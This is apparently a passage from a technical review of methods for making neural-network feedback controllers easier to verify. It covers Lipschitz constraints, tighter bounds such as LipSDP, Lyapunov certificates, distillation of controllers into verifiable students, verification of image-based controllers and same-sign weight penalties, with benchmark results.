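| Method | Stretch factors after one step | Guaranteed limit on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.7 and 0.9 | none |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 2.7 and 1 | none |
| Product penalty, other norms multiplying to 4 | 2.6 and 1 | none |
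| Projection with a cap of 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 0.33 | 1 |

Some layers satisfy a limit whatever values their parameters take. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses several such designs, one of which makes the weight matrix orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix does not change the length of vectors, so its norm is exactly 1. The weight matrix is computed from a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S by the Cayley transform, (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, S has a single free number a, and the result is a rotation by twice the arctangent of a. The optimiser can give a any value, so no projection is necessary. To get a Lipschitz limit of γ instead of 1, Wei and colleagues multiply both the input and the output of the network by √γ.

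Choosing the limit requires some knowledge of the task. In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) train a controller with a Lipschitz constant of at most α to imitate an expert. A measurement error of size ζ can then change the control input by at most αζ. But if the expert's own Lipschitz constant is greater than α, no permitted controller can match the expert everywhere. Al Makdah and colleagues also observed that making the controller more robust worsened its performance when there were no disturbances.

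Wei and colleagues derive their limits from LQR, a classical linear controller, for the same plant. They set γ to the spectral norm of the LQR gain matrix or slightly above, which gives 3 for a path-following vehicle, 38 for a pendulum and 84 for a pole on a cart. These values also depend on the units. If the controller returned its force in kilonewtons instead of newtons, its Lipschitz constant would be a thousand times smaller, but verification would be no easier.

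### Why the product of norms overestimates

The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 1. Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2, and rescaling the neurons cannot reduce it. A network of five such blocks in sequence still computes |x|, but the product is 32.

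The product is too high because it is calculated as if both neurons responded fully at the same time, when one of them is always off. A constraint based on the product therefore rules out some functions whose actual Lipschitz constant is within the limit. With both layers of this network capped at a norm of 1, the largest multiple of |x| it can represent is |x|/2.

The product bound is also loose when successive layers stretch different directions. Luo reports an estimate by Virmaux and Scaman for wide layers in which one singular value dominates and the most stretched directions are random and independent. The true constant is then about the product divided by π once for each pair of neighbouring layers, so the product for four layers is about 31 times too high. The estimate does not apply to real controllers, because training makes the directions dependent, or to orthogonal layers, which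 stretch all directions equally.

A tighter bound has to consider the layers together. Suppose the input of the |x| network changes by d, and the outputs of its two ReLUs change by p and q. A ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0. The change in the network's output is p + q, and

(p + q)² = d² − (d − p + q)² − 2p(d − p) − 2q(−d − q) ≤ d².

This proves that the constant is at most 1. LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues that Luo reviews, finds proofs of this form automatically. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, it looks for the smallest t such that

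‖W₂h‖² + 2hᵀT(W₁d − h) ≤ t‖d‖²

for all vectors d and h. T is a diagonal matrix with one non-negative multiplier per neuron, which the method also chooses. The Lipschitz constant is then at most √t. Finding t and T is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. For |x|, both multipliers are 1 and so is t. For the badly scaled network with weights of 10 and 0.1, the method returns the exact constant √2, because the multipliers 0.02 and 200 compensate for the scaling.

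Wei and colleagues also use a layer whose design combines the two weight matrices in a similar way. Leaving out a scaling matrix, this sandwich layer computes

√2·Aᵀσ(√2·Bh + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where σ is the activation function. Each of the two matrices √2·Aᵀ and √2·B can have a norm of up to √2, so the product of norms allows a constant of 2. The condition on A and B nevertheless guarantees that the layer's constant is at most 1. With single numbers instead of matrices, the reason is simple: the steepest slope is 2AB, and it cannot exceed A² + B² = 1. A sandwich layer followed by a linear layer of norm 1 can represent |x| exactly, with a certified constant of 1.

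Local bounds are tighter because they cover only the current set of states. If x is between 1 and 2, the second ReLU in the |x| network is off, and the product of the norms without it is 1. If the interval contains zero, both neurons can be active and the product is 2 again. Local bounds therefore lose their advantage as the enclosure grows. LipMIP, a method by Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact local constant of a ReLU network by integer programming, though only for certain norms. Other methods estimate the constant from sampled slopes, and Luo points out that these estimates are often close but not guaranteed.

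Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Luo describes semidefinite and integer programming as needing considerably more computation than the simpler methods. In the verifier by Badings and colleagues, a typical benchmark takes 10 to 30 rounds of about 20 seconds each, and both networks change between rounds, so a bound that takes a minute to compute may add more time than it saves. Using fast weighted-norm bounds and a grid refined only where necessary, they proved that a linear system reaches its target with a probability of at least 99.995%. A baseline with the same training framework but without these improvements could not verify the higher probabilities within an hour, so the gain came from the verifier.

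### The cart-pendulum experiment

Huang and colleagues (2019) also tested whether a smaller Lipschitz bound helps reachability analysis. In their test, the controller has to keep a pendulum upright on a cart. The cart has a mass of 2.4, and the pendulum has a mass of 0.23 and a length of 0.36. The cart starts at a position between 2.5 and 2.55 and must be between 2 and 4 after 25 control steps.

The original controller was a ReLU network with five layers of widths 100, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and a Lipschitz bound of 874.5. ReachNN's error bound for this network grew rapidly, and by step 10 it was too large for further analysis to be useful. Simulated trajectories showed no such growth, so it came from the computed enclosure rather than the behaviour of the control loop.

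They then trained a replacement. They sampled inputs and outputs of the original network and used gradient descent to minimise

(average imitation loss) + λ · (product of the layers' spectral norms).

The new controller had three ReLU layers of 50 neurons each and a Lipschitz bound of 14.7. It stabilised the pendulum in simulation about as well as the original. With polynomials of the same degree as before, ReachNN produced much tighter enclosures that followed the simulated trajectories closely. Fan and colleagues later developed this kind of retraining into a distillation method with two objectives.

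Lowering the Lipschitz bound reduces ReachNN's sampling error proportionally. With ten grid cells along each side of the initial box, or 10,000 samples, this error would be 8.7 for the original network and 0.15 for the new one. The actual errors are smaller because ReachNN computes a local bound at each step.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the architecture also changed. A product of norms over five layers tends to be larger than a product over three. If the new network's three layers had equal norms, each would be 2.45, and five such layers would have a bound of 88. The original network also has a layer with a single neuron, so everything after that layer depends on one number. Huang and colleagues did not report a three-layer network trained without the penalty, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

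It is also unclear how much the controller's real sensitivity fell. Huang and colleagues use the bound as a stand-in for the true constant, and part of the drop from 874.5 to 14.7 may come from a tighter bound. ReachNN would benefit either way, but a tool that does not use the bound, such as Verisig, might not. Huang and colleagues conjecture that polynomials also fit the new controller more closely, but they did not measure this separately.

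### Lipschitz limits on certificates

Recent work often applies Lipschitz limits to a second network, which serves as a certificate. A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability. It is zero at the state where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory. If V decreases everywhere on the boundary of the region where V ≤ r, no trajectory can leave that region. The region therefore encloses the reachable set at all later times, so a program can check V once instead of computing an enclosure for every step.

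Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, define a certificate whose conditions depend on its own Lipschitz constant. It proves that a system with random disturbances eventually enters a target region and stays there. V must fall on average wherever it is at least M, and outside the target region it must be at least

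M + L_V·Δ + δ,

where L_V is a Lipschitz bound for V, Δ is the furthest that the state can move in one step and δ is a positive margin. The middle term ensures that one step from a state with V ≤ M cannot take V above M + L_V·Δ.

A loose bound makes this condition harder to satisfy. Suppose V has a true Lipschitz constant of 2, with Δ = 0.5 and δ = 1. With an exact bound, V has to rise by 2 between the inner set where V ≤ M and the edge of the target region, which takes a distance of at least 1. With a bound of 10, V has to rise by 6, which takes a distance of at least 3, and the inner set may no longer fit inside the target region. The benefit comes from tightening the bound, since a flatter V does not help by itself. If the true constant and the bound are both 1, V has to rise by only 1.5, but this takes a distance of at least 1.5.

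Wei and colleagues train a Lyapunov function V and a controller together, both with built-in Lipschitz limits. Their certificates allow for bounded disturbances, so V needs to decrease only outside a small ball around the equilibrium. Their verifier rewrites each condition as Φ(x) ≥ 0, starts with a box that covers the state space, and calculates a lower bound for Φ on it. If the bound is negative, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

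With only a Lipschitz bound K, the lower bound is the value of Φ at the centre of the box minus K times the distance to a corner. Wei and colleagues get a tighter one from the second derivative. They use the slope at the centre and subtract

½·H·(distance to a corner)²,

where H bounds the second derivative. For an L-layer network with orthogonal or spectrally normalised layers and a Lipschitz limit of γ, H is at most γ^1.5 · s · (L − 1), where s is the largest second derivative of the activation function. For a two-layer tanh network with γ = 1, this gives 0.77. If the corner is 0.1 away, the subtracted term is 0.004, whereas the simpler method subtracts 0.1. The slope at the centre also lowers the bound, but it is the actual slope, which is often far below K. Other terms, including one for the controller's Lipschitz limit, enter the check that V falls, because it also involves the controller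 and the plant.

The table gives their average times for this check with a two-layer certificate. dReal is a general solver for nonlinear inequalities that runs on an ordinary processor, while the other two programs used a graphics processor.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | New verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 989 s, 2 of 4 runs timed out | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
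| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 3.8 s | numerical failure | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s, 3 of 4 runs timed out | numerical failure | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | over 4 h | numerical failure | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | numerical failure | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | 9.5 h |

All three programs checked the same Lipschitz-limited networks, so the table compares verifiers, not training methods. A Lipschitz limit alone was not enough to make verification fast, since dReal still failed on the larger systems. The new verifier also failed to finish within four hours on the pole and cart when it used only the Lipschitz bound K, but it took 13 seconds with the bounds on higher derivatives. On the pendulum, using only K was faster, taking 0.17 seconds instead of 0.71.

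α,β-CROWN did better on the easier condition that V is positive. For the pole and cart it took 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for the new verifier and more than an hour for dReal.

Wei and colleagues compared orthogonal networks with ordinary ones only at random initialisation, and did not time the verification of trained ordinary networks. For tanh networks with layers of 16 neurons, the bound on the second derivative grew much faster with depth in the ordinary networks than in the orthogonal ones.

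The type of layer also affected the results. On the pendulum, the region that trajectories were proven never to leave covered 59.5% of the state space with spectral normalisation, 61.3% with orthogonal layers and 73.8% with sandwich layers. This fits the |x| example, in which the sandwich layer could represent a function that separate norm limits ruled out. On the pole and cart, the region covered almost the same share with all three designs, 5.3% to 5.4%.

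In another experiment, Wei and colleagues varied the certificate's Lipschitz limit. The times are again for the check that V falls.

| System | Lipschitz limits on V | Verification times |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1, 2, 4 | 0.72 s, 0.73 s, 0.71 s |
| Pole on a cart | 1, 2, 4 | 11 s, 15 s, 18 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.5, 1 | 293 s, 506 s |
| Robot arm | 0.5, 1 | 5.1 h, 9.5 h |

Lower limits saved time on the larger systems, but much less than the worst-case theory allows. With the simplest bound, the maximum number of boxes is proportional to Kⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. Halving K for the robot arm, which has eight state variables, would divide that maximum by 256, whereas halving the limit on V cut the measured time by a factor of 1.9.

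Wei and colleagues point out that even this saving is partly illusory, because the verifier ends up working with lower relative precision. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive number gives another valid one. Halving the Lipschitz limit shrinks both V and the errors in its bounds, but the verifier's tolerance stays at 10⁻⁶. A very low limit also flattens V so much that training becomes harder.

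Wei and colleagues left the controllers' own Lipschitz limits unchanged in this experiment, so they did not test whether lowering them also reduces the number of boxes. It should, because the simplest bound for checking that V falls contains the product of the Lipschitz limits on V and on the controller.

The evidence that limiting a controller's weight norms makes the closed loop easier to verify is therefore indirect. It consists of the error formulas, the cart-pendulum comparison (in which the architecture also changed), and experiments on certificates. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on the same data with different strengths of weight decay or different norm caps, then run the same reachability tool on the controllers that perform equally well.

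## Retraining a finished controller to make it easier to verify

Many controllers are already trained when verification begins, often by another team, and often come without their training data. Distillation can turn such a controller into one that is easier to verify. A program samples states, runs the existing controller (the teacher) on each, and trains a new network (the student) to return the same control inputs. The program needs only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher can be a network, a classical controller or any other function, and the program can generate unlimited examples.

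Engineers first used distillation to compress large networks, but a smaller student can also be easier to verify. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on DAVE-2, which computes steering angles from camera images. The original network has 82,669 neurons, and the verifier Neurify ran for an average of 20,000 seconds per property and returned "unknown". A student with 161 neurons took 30 seconds, but the mean squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's was 0.062. Another student, with 74,045 neurons, reduced the difference to 0.008 and took about 5,000 seconds per property. It had only 10% fewer neurons than the original but also three fewer layers, so neuron count alone is a poor predictor of verification time. These properties concern a single pass through the network, not a closed loop.

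Fan and colleagues instead gave the student the same architecture as the teacher and tried to lower the student's Lipschitz bound. Because the architectures match, the student can in principle copy the teacher exactly, and any difference in verification must come from the weights.

### Balancing copying error and Lipschitz bound

Their method has two losses:

J_copy(θ) = average of (κ(x; θ) − κ_teacher(x))² over sampled states x,

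J_Lip(θ) = (L(θ) − L_target)²,

where L(θ) is the product of the layers' norms. With a target of zero, J_Lip always pushes the bound down. With a positive target, it stops pushing once the bound gets there.

The obvious approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the two, much as Huang and colleagues did for the cart-pendulum. Fan and colleagues rejected this because the weight is hard to choose, and because a weighted sum gives no sign of whether the bound could fall further without increasing the copying error. A longer gradient can also dominate the average. Their algorithm therefore compares the directions of the two gradients at each iteration. I.e. it computes g_copy and g_Lip, the directions in which each loss increases fastest, and then chooses a vector to step against:

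1. If the gradients agree, meaning that the angle between them is less than 90°, the program uses the direction halfway between them. The length of the step is the average of the two gradients' projections on this direction.
2. If they conflict and the copying error is above a tolerance ε, the program uses g_copy but first removes its component along g_Lip. For a small enough step, the copying error falls and the Lipschitz bound stays almost the same.
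3. If they conflict and the copying error is below ε, the priority switches. The program uses g_Lip without its component along g_copy, which lowers the bound and barely affects the copying error.

For example, suppose the network has two weights and the gradients are g_copy = (2, 0) and g_Lip = (6, 8). The plain average, (4, 4), is 45° away from g_copy but only 8° from g_Lip. The algorithm uses (4.8, 2.4), which lies on the bisector, 27° from each gradient. If g_Lip is (−6, 8) instead, the gradients conflict. The plain average would be (−2, 4), and stepping against it would increase the copying error. While the copying error is too large, the algorithm uses (1.28, 0.96), which is perpendicular to g_Lip. Once the error is small enough, it uses (0, 8), which is perpendicular to g_copy.

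The tolerance varies at random to help training escape local optima. Each time the gradients conflict, the program draws a new value between 0.5ε and 1.5ε. It always accepts the new value if the current copying error is lower, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that shrinks as training goes on.

Training stops when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero, because no step can then improve one objective without harming the other. It also stops when the copying error is within the tolerance and switching priority no longer lowers the bound. This description is a better basis for an implementation than the published pseudocode, which adds the current bound to a list before testing whether that bound is smaller than everything in the list, so the test can never succeed.

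Removing a component does not fully protect the other objective, because real steps have a finite length. In Fan and colleagues' published training curves, the copying error often fell while the bound rose, and the reverse happened when the priority switched. Over the whole run the bound fell, and the final network had a small copying error.

The method still has settings to choose, but ε is easier to interpret than a weight λ because it is a squared error in the control input. The tolerance can still be loose. In the experiment described next, steering ranged from −1 to 1 and ε was 0.05, which, as a mean squared error, allows a typical deviation of 0.22, or 11% of the steering range.

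### The Dubins car

A Dubins car moves at a constant speed v, and its controller sets only the turning rate u:

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = u.

Fan and colleagues placed such a car in a corridor with a square obstacle. The car has v = 1 and starts with x between −4.5 and −4.4, and y and the heading θ each between 0 and 0.1. At step 40 it must be in a target square with sides of 0.75, without having touched the walls or the obstacle.

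They computed an optimal controller numerically and trained a network on 1.3 million of its state-control pairs. The network had two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and a tanh output. They then treated it as a finished controller whose training data was unavailable, and distilled it twice, with Lipschitz targets of 100 and 0. Each iteration used 100,000 queries to the original network. For the tool Verisig, which cannot handle ReLUs, they trained a tanh controller and retrained it in the same way.

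| Tool | Lipschitz bound | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 244.3 (original) | unknown at step 15 | 13 h |
| ReachNN | 100.0 | unknown at step 34 | 13,765 s |
| ReachNN | 13.1 | verified at step 40 | 4,657 s |
| Verisig | 348.6 (original) | unknown at step 6 | 15 s |
| Verisig | 150.4 | unknown at step 14 | 12 s |
| Verisig | 17.1 | unknown at step 18 | 12 s |

ReachNN failed to verify the original controller but completed the proof after retraining. The original met the requirement in simulation, but the enclosure ReachNN computed for it overlapped the forbidden region at step 15. The time per step fell from 52 minutes for the original to under 2 minutes for the last student, a factor of 27. With three inputs and a fixed precision, ReachNN's sampling rule would predict a factor of about 6,500, so the tool presumably used much looser error bounds for the original.

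Cutting the bound by a factor of 20 delayed Verisig's failure but did not prevent it, and even for the best student the analysis got less than halfway to step 40. The enclosures still looked tight when the program stopped, but the remainder interval exploded in the next control step. Fan and colleagues suggest that a larger Lipschitz constant activates more neurons, giving Verisig a larger model to analyse. This is doubtful for tanh networks, because their neurons do not switch on and off. Wider input ranges at the neurons are again a more likely cause.

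This is better evidence than the cart-pendulum experiment because the architecture stayed the same. The clearest comparison is between the two ReachNN students, which had the same teacher and training method and differed only in their target. But each setting had only one network. Also, no student was trained on the copying error alone, so distillation by itself may have changed how easy the controller was to verify.

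The controllers also behaved differently. The student with a bound of 13.1 turned more slowly than the others, so the car passed closer to the obstacle. ReachNN proved that the car never hits the obstacle in the model, but a real car would have less room for disturbances that the model omits. The three controllers therefore had different true reachable sets, so the change in the enclosures was not due only to a change in over-approximation error. Fan and colleagues also compared three tools on a smaller two-dimensional system, where the benefit of retraining depended strongly on the tool.

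### Mixing controllers before distillation

A student can also copy a combination of controllers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, start with several imperfect controllers for the same plant, which they call experts. A small network reads the state and gives each expert κᵢ a weight aᵢ, and the combined control input is

u = a₁κ₁(x) + … + aₙκₙ(x),

clipped to the permitted range. The weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Reinforcement learning trains the weighting network with a large penalty for leaving the safe region and a reward for using little energy. The mixture usually controls the system better than either expert, but it contains several controllers plus a network that blends them, and existing tools could not verify it.

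Wang and colleagues therefore distil the mixture into a single student network. They try to lower its Lipschitz bound indirectly, with an L2 penalty on the weights and adversarial training. With some probability, the program shifts a sampled state by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the copying error, but still trains the student to return the mixture's output for the original state. The shift adds an error of about the student's slope there times the size of the shift, so training favours gentler slopes.

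They tested the method on three systems: a Van der Pol oscillator with two state variables, a system with three, and a cart-pole with four. For each, they compared a plainly distilled student with a regularised one. The safe-control rate is the share of 500 random starting states from which the simulated system stays safe, and energy is the sum of the absolute control inputs over a run. The attacks shifted the measured state by 10–15% of its range.

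| System | Distillation | Lipschitz bound | Safe-control rate | Energy | Safe-control rate under attack | Energy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | plain | 20.5 | 98.4% | 94.6 | 95.2% | 837.3 |
| Oscillator | regularised | 7.6 | 98.8% | 86.2 | 98.8% | 132.1 |
| Three variables | plain | 12.1 | 97.6% | 12.3 | 91.6% | 149.2 |
| Three variables | regularised | 7.1 | 99.0% | 11.8 | 98.2% | 25.7 |
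| Pole on a cart | plain | 126.1 | 99.0% | 29.0 | 92.2% | 30.6 |
| Pole on a cart | regularised | 72.5 | 98.6% | 27.7 | 96.0% | 29.1 |

For the oscillator, they computed an invariant set, which no trajectory can leave, so every start inside it is safe. This took about 32 minutes for the regularised student and around 11 hours for the plain one. The plain student also needed polynomials of higher degree, and its invariant set was still more conservative. For the system with three variables, they analysed 15 control steps from a small initial set. The program verified the regularised student within minutes, but crashed with a memory fault on the plain one after 12 steps. They reported no formal verification for the pole on a cart.

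Regularisation barely affected control performance. Without attacks, the safe-control rates of the two oscillator students differ by two starting states out of 500, as do those of the two students for the pole on a cart, and the regularised students used slightly less energy on all three systems. The experiment therefore comes close to holding control performance fixed while changing how easy the controller is to verify. However, it does not separate the effect of the L2 penalty from that of adversarial training, and it has verification results for only two systems.

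Most of the improvement in safety came from mixing. The individual experts had safe-control rates of 79% to 91%, compared with 98% to 99% for the mixtures. A low Lipschitz bound is no use unless the controller also keeps the system safe. One expert for the three-variable system, a polynomial controller, had a bound of just 0.72, but its safe-control rate was 88.6%, the lower of that system's two experts.

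### From student to teacher

In both projects the student replaces the teacher, so the proof covers the controller that will run, and it holds even if the student is an inaccurate copy. If the teacher stays in the control loop, a proof about the student doesn't cover the teacher unless there is a bound on how much the two differ.

A small average difference between the copy and the teacher does not guarantee that if one is safe, the other is too. A mean squared error of 0.05 can mean that the copy is perfect on 95% of the states and has an error of 1 on the rest, and the teacher may steer into an obstacle in some of those remaining states. Small errors can also add up over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the related point that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run.

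A bound on the maximum error between teacher and student would let a verifier enclose the teacher's reachable set by analysing the student. Suppose their outputs differ by at most ε at every state in the current enclosure, and a set U contains all the student's outputs there. Widening U by ε on each side gives a set that contains all the teacher's outputs. If the verifier uses the widened set at every step, its enclosure also contains the teacher's reachable set, by the same induction that makes ordinary reachability analysis sound.

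The extra width depends on how the loop responds to errors. In the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, a student with u = −0.7x halves the distance from zero at every step. If its teacher can differ from it by up to 0.05, the bound on |x| follows r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.05 and settles at 0.1. For a student with a smaller Lipschitz constant, u = −0.3x, and the same maximum copying error, the bound follows r⁺ = 0.9r + 0.05 and settles at 0.5. Lowering a student's Lipschitz constant can therefore make a proof about the teacher harder, even if the copying error stays the same.

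Reachability tools can compute the maximum error between the teacher and the student. Chen, Mo and colleagues did this in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation* (2024) for a random ReLU teacher with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and a student with two layers of five. Over the input square [0, 0.5]², the outputs were guaranteed to be within 0.107 of each other. They picked inputs with large differences, corrected the training targets there and distilled again, which reduced the guaranteed bound to 0.069. The networks were tiny and were not controllers. The method also has to propagate sets through the teacher, which distillation was meant to avoid, although one pass over the region takes much less computation than analysing the whole closed loop.

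The teacher can be a controller that solves an optimisation problem to find each control input, instead of a network, as in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025). The paper replaces this controller with a trained network for the reachability analysis, and uses a bound on the distance between the two systems' trajectories to extend the result to the original system.

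### Image-based controllers

Controllers that take camera images as input are harder to verify. Their inputs have thousands of dimensions, and there is usually no equation that gives the image for each state, so a verifier cannot propagate a set of states through the camera. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by training students that take the physical state as input instead. They run the image-based controller in a setting where the true state is known, record the states and control inputs, and train the students on this data with the two-objective method of Fan and colleagues. The students have two layers of 20 neurons, which is small enough for the reachability tool POLAR to analyse.

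The image-based controller stays in charge, so they have to bound its difference from the student. They estimate this bound with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. For each region of initial states, they simulate both controllers from the same 60 random starts and record the largest difference along each pair of trajectories. For 95% confidence, the bound is the value with rank

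⌈(60 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 58

when the 60 differences are in increasing order.

There are two ways to use such a bound. Trajectory inflation measures the distance between the states and expands the student's finished enclosure by that amount. Action inflation measures the difference between the control inputs and widens the controller's output at every step. Action inflation tends to be looser, because the verifier has to allow for the worst control error at each step and the effects accumulate.

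The table gives the share of truly safe initial regions that each method verified, using several students per system. Geng and colleagues used simulation to judge which regions were truly safe. The sampling-only baseline applies conformal prediction to the image-based controller without a student or reachability analysis.

| System | Sampling only | Trajectory inflation | Action inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
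| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Pole on a cart | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

With trajectory inflation, combining distillation with reachability analysis verified more than sampling alone on all three systems. At least 97.9% of the regions that these multi-student methods declared safe were truly safe. Splitting the task between students helped most for action inflation on the pendulum, where a single student verified only 6%. Verifying each system took about six hours and between 14,000 and 50,000 runs of the reachability tool.

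Geng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on random samples gives up the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification. Conformal prediction supports only the claim that the image-based controller's trajectory from one random start has at least a 95% chance of staying within the inflated enclosure. They state the stronger claim that the enclosure contains the controller's whole reachable set with 95% probability, but two of the 60 sampled trajectories can already fall outside it.

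Geng and colleagues' training loop trades off a low Lipschitz bound against an accurate copy of the teacher. If verification fails on a region because the student differs too much from the teacher, the program halves the permitted copying error and splits the region. If the copy is good enough but the enclosure misses the goal, the program halves the Lipschitz threshold instead. They report that halving the threshold almost always tightens the enclosure but may increase the difference from the teacher, and with it the inflation. The best student has the smallest enclosure once the inflation is added. They did not compare their students with ones trained without the Lipschitz objective, so we cannot tell how much that objective contributed.

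More recent work often keeps the image-based controller and replaces the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to generate an image from each state, then verifies the generator and the controller together. One of its losses is the squared difference between the controller's outputs for the generated and the real image. Distillation uses the same kind of loss to train a student to copy a controller, but here it trains the generator to produce images that the controller responds to as it would to real ones. Earlier generators also took random numbers as input, and a verifier has to allow for a wide range of these. Without them, the computed intervals for how well the system meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Most of the remaining excess width came from the vision part.

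Their proofs hold for the loop with the generated images, so the difference left to account for is between the generator's images and the camera's, rather than between the student and the teacher. The same is true of *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which keeps the random inputs to represent conditions such as lighting and weather.

Image-based controllers can also be retrained. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) starts with a controller that is safe in tests and fine-tunes it until it is provably safe with generated images. Training keeps the new controller close to the original so that it does not lose too much performance.

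### Repairing only the parts that fail

Distillation changes a controller everywhere, as the slower turns of the Dubins car illustrate. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) object in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that such changes may introduce new failures. Their method, ReachECO, uses the failed reachability analysis to decide where to change the controller and leaves the rest unchanged.

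The retraining method works for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and return one fixed action in each. A verifier can then use the exact control input for each cell instead of approximating a network. The remaining over-approximation comes from the plant and from enclosing the states in boxes.

When a step fails, ReachECO looks for a different action in the cells concerned. Sometimes no action there can prevent the failure, for example because a car is already going too fast to brake in time. The program then goes back one step and looks for an action that allows a safe continuation, which must now be one step longer. It repeats this until it finds a repair or runs out of earlier steps. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so the program must also find a combination that fixes every failure.

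Kresse and colleagues prove that the search always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe, though it may end with "unknown". Gradient-based retraining is not guaranteed to produce a verifiable controller. They repaired controllers on three benchmarks, including a docking task and a car. ReachECO may still change an action that was already safe, because the verifier cannot distinguish a dangerous action from a safe one whose enclosure is too large.

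## Weight signs, sparsity and stable activations

Norm limits and Lipschitz penalties make weights smaller. Training can also change which weights are positive, which are zero, and how large each neuron's bias is compared with its incoming weights. The signs matter because interval analysis does not account for cancellation between terms of opposite sign, however small the weights are.

### The same-sign theorem

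Lin, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *T4V*, looked for a property of the weights that prevents this. They call a matrix same-sign if it does not mix positive and negative entries. They prove that if every matrix in a chain of linear layers is same-sign, layer-by-layer interval analysis gives the smallest possible box, the same one obtained by multiplying the matrices first and applying interval analysis once.

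They prove this by induction, but it also follows from comparing the radii of the two boxes. The smallest box has radius |A_M⋯A₁|r, and the computed box has radius |A_M|⋯|A₁|r. A same-sign matrix A equals |A| or −|A|, so the product A_M⋯A₁ equals |A_M|⋯|A₁| or its negative. In both cases its absolute value is |A_M|⋯|A₁|, so the two radii are equal.

Lin and colleagues give an example of what happens otherwise. Two inputs each range over [−0.01, 0.01], the hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the output is 5 times the first neuron minus 3 times the second. The network therefore computes −4(x₁ + x₂), so its exact range is [−0.08, 0.08]. Interval analysis bounds the hidden neurons by ±0.02 and ±0.06, and the output by ±(5 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.06), which gives [−0.28, 0.28].

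Changing the weight −3 to 3 makes every layer same-sign, but the computed interval stays at [−0.28, 0.28]. The interval is now exact only because the network has become more sensitive and computes 14(x₁ + x₂). To narrow the interval, training has to produce weights that compute the original function without the cancellation, for instance by using −4 times the first hidden neuron and ignoring the second. This gives [−0.08, 0.08].

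The theorem covers only linear layers, but the result extends to networks with ReLU or tanh activations. Raising an input to a layer never lowers its outputs if the weights are all non-negative, and never raises them if the weights are all non-positive. ReLU and tanh preserve this order because they are non-decreasing. Each output of the network is therefore either non-decreasing in every input or non-increasing in every input, so its minimum and maximum over the input box are at two opposite corners. Interval analysis returns exactly these two values.

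### A penalty on negative weights

Lin and colleagues considered a hard constraint too restrictive, so they used a penalty:

L = α·L_task + (1 − α)·L_sign, with L_sign = Σ (γ‖W⁻‖ + (1 − γ)‖W⁺‖).

The sum runs over the layers. W⁻ contains a layer's negative weights and W⁺ its positive ones, with zeros elsewhere, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With the chosen γ = 0.9, the penalty is nine times as strong on the negative part as on the positive part. After training, the remaining negative weights were almost zero, whereas ordinary training gave weights with a bell-shaped distribution around zero.

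The networks classified images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The program had to prove that changing the pixels, each by up to a given amount, never alters the classification.

| Network | Accuracy without penalties | Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Time limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 neurons | 95.6% | 20 | 60 s |
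| MNIST, 2 layers of 200 neurons | 95.8% | 15 | 60 s |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 neurons | 97.5% | 8 | 60 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers and one of 128 neurons | 73.4% | 3 | 120 s |

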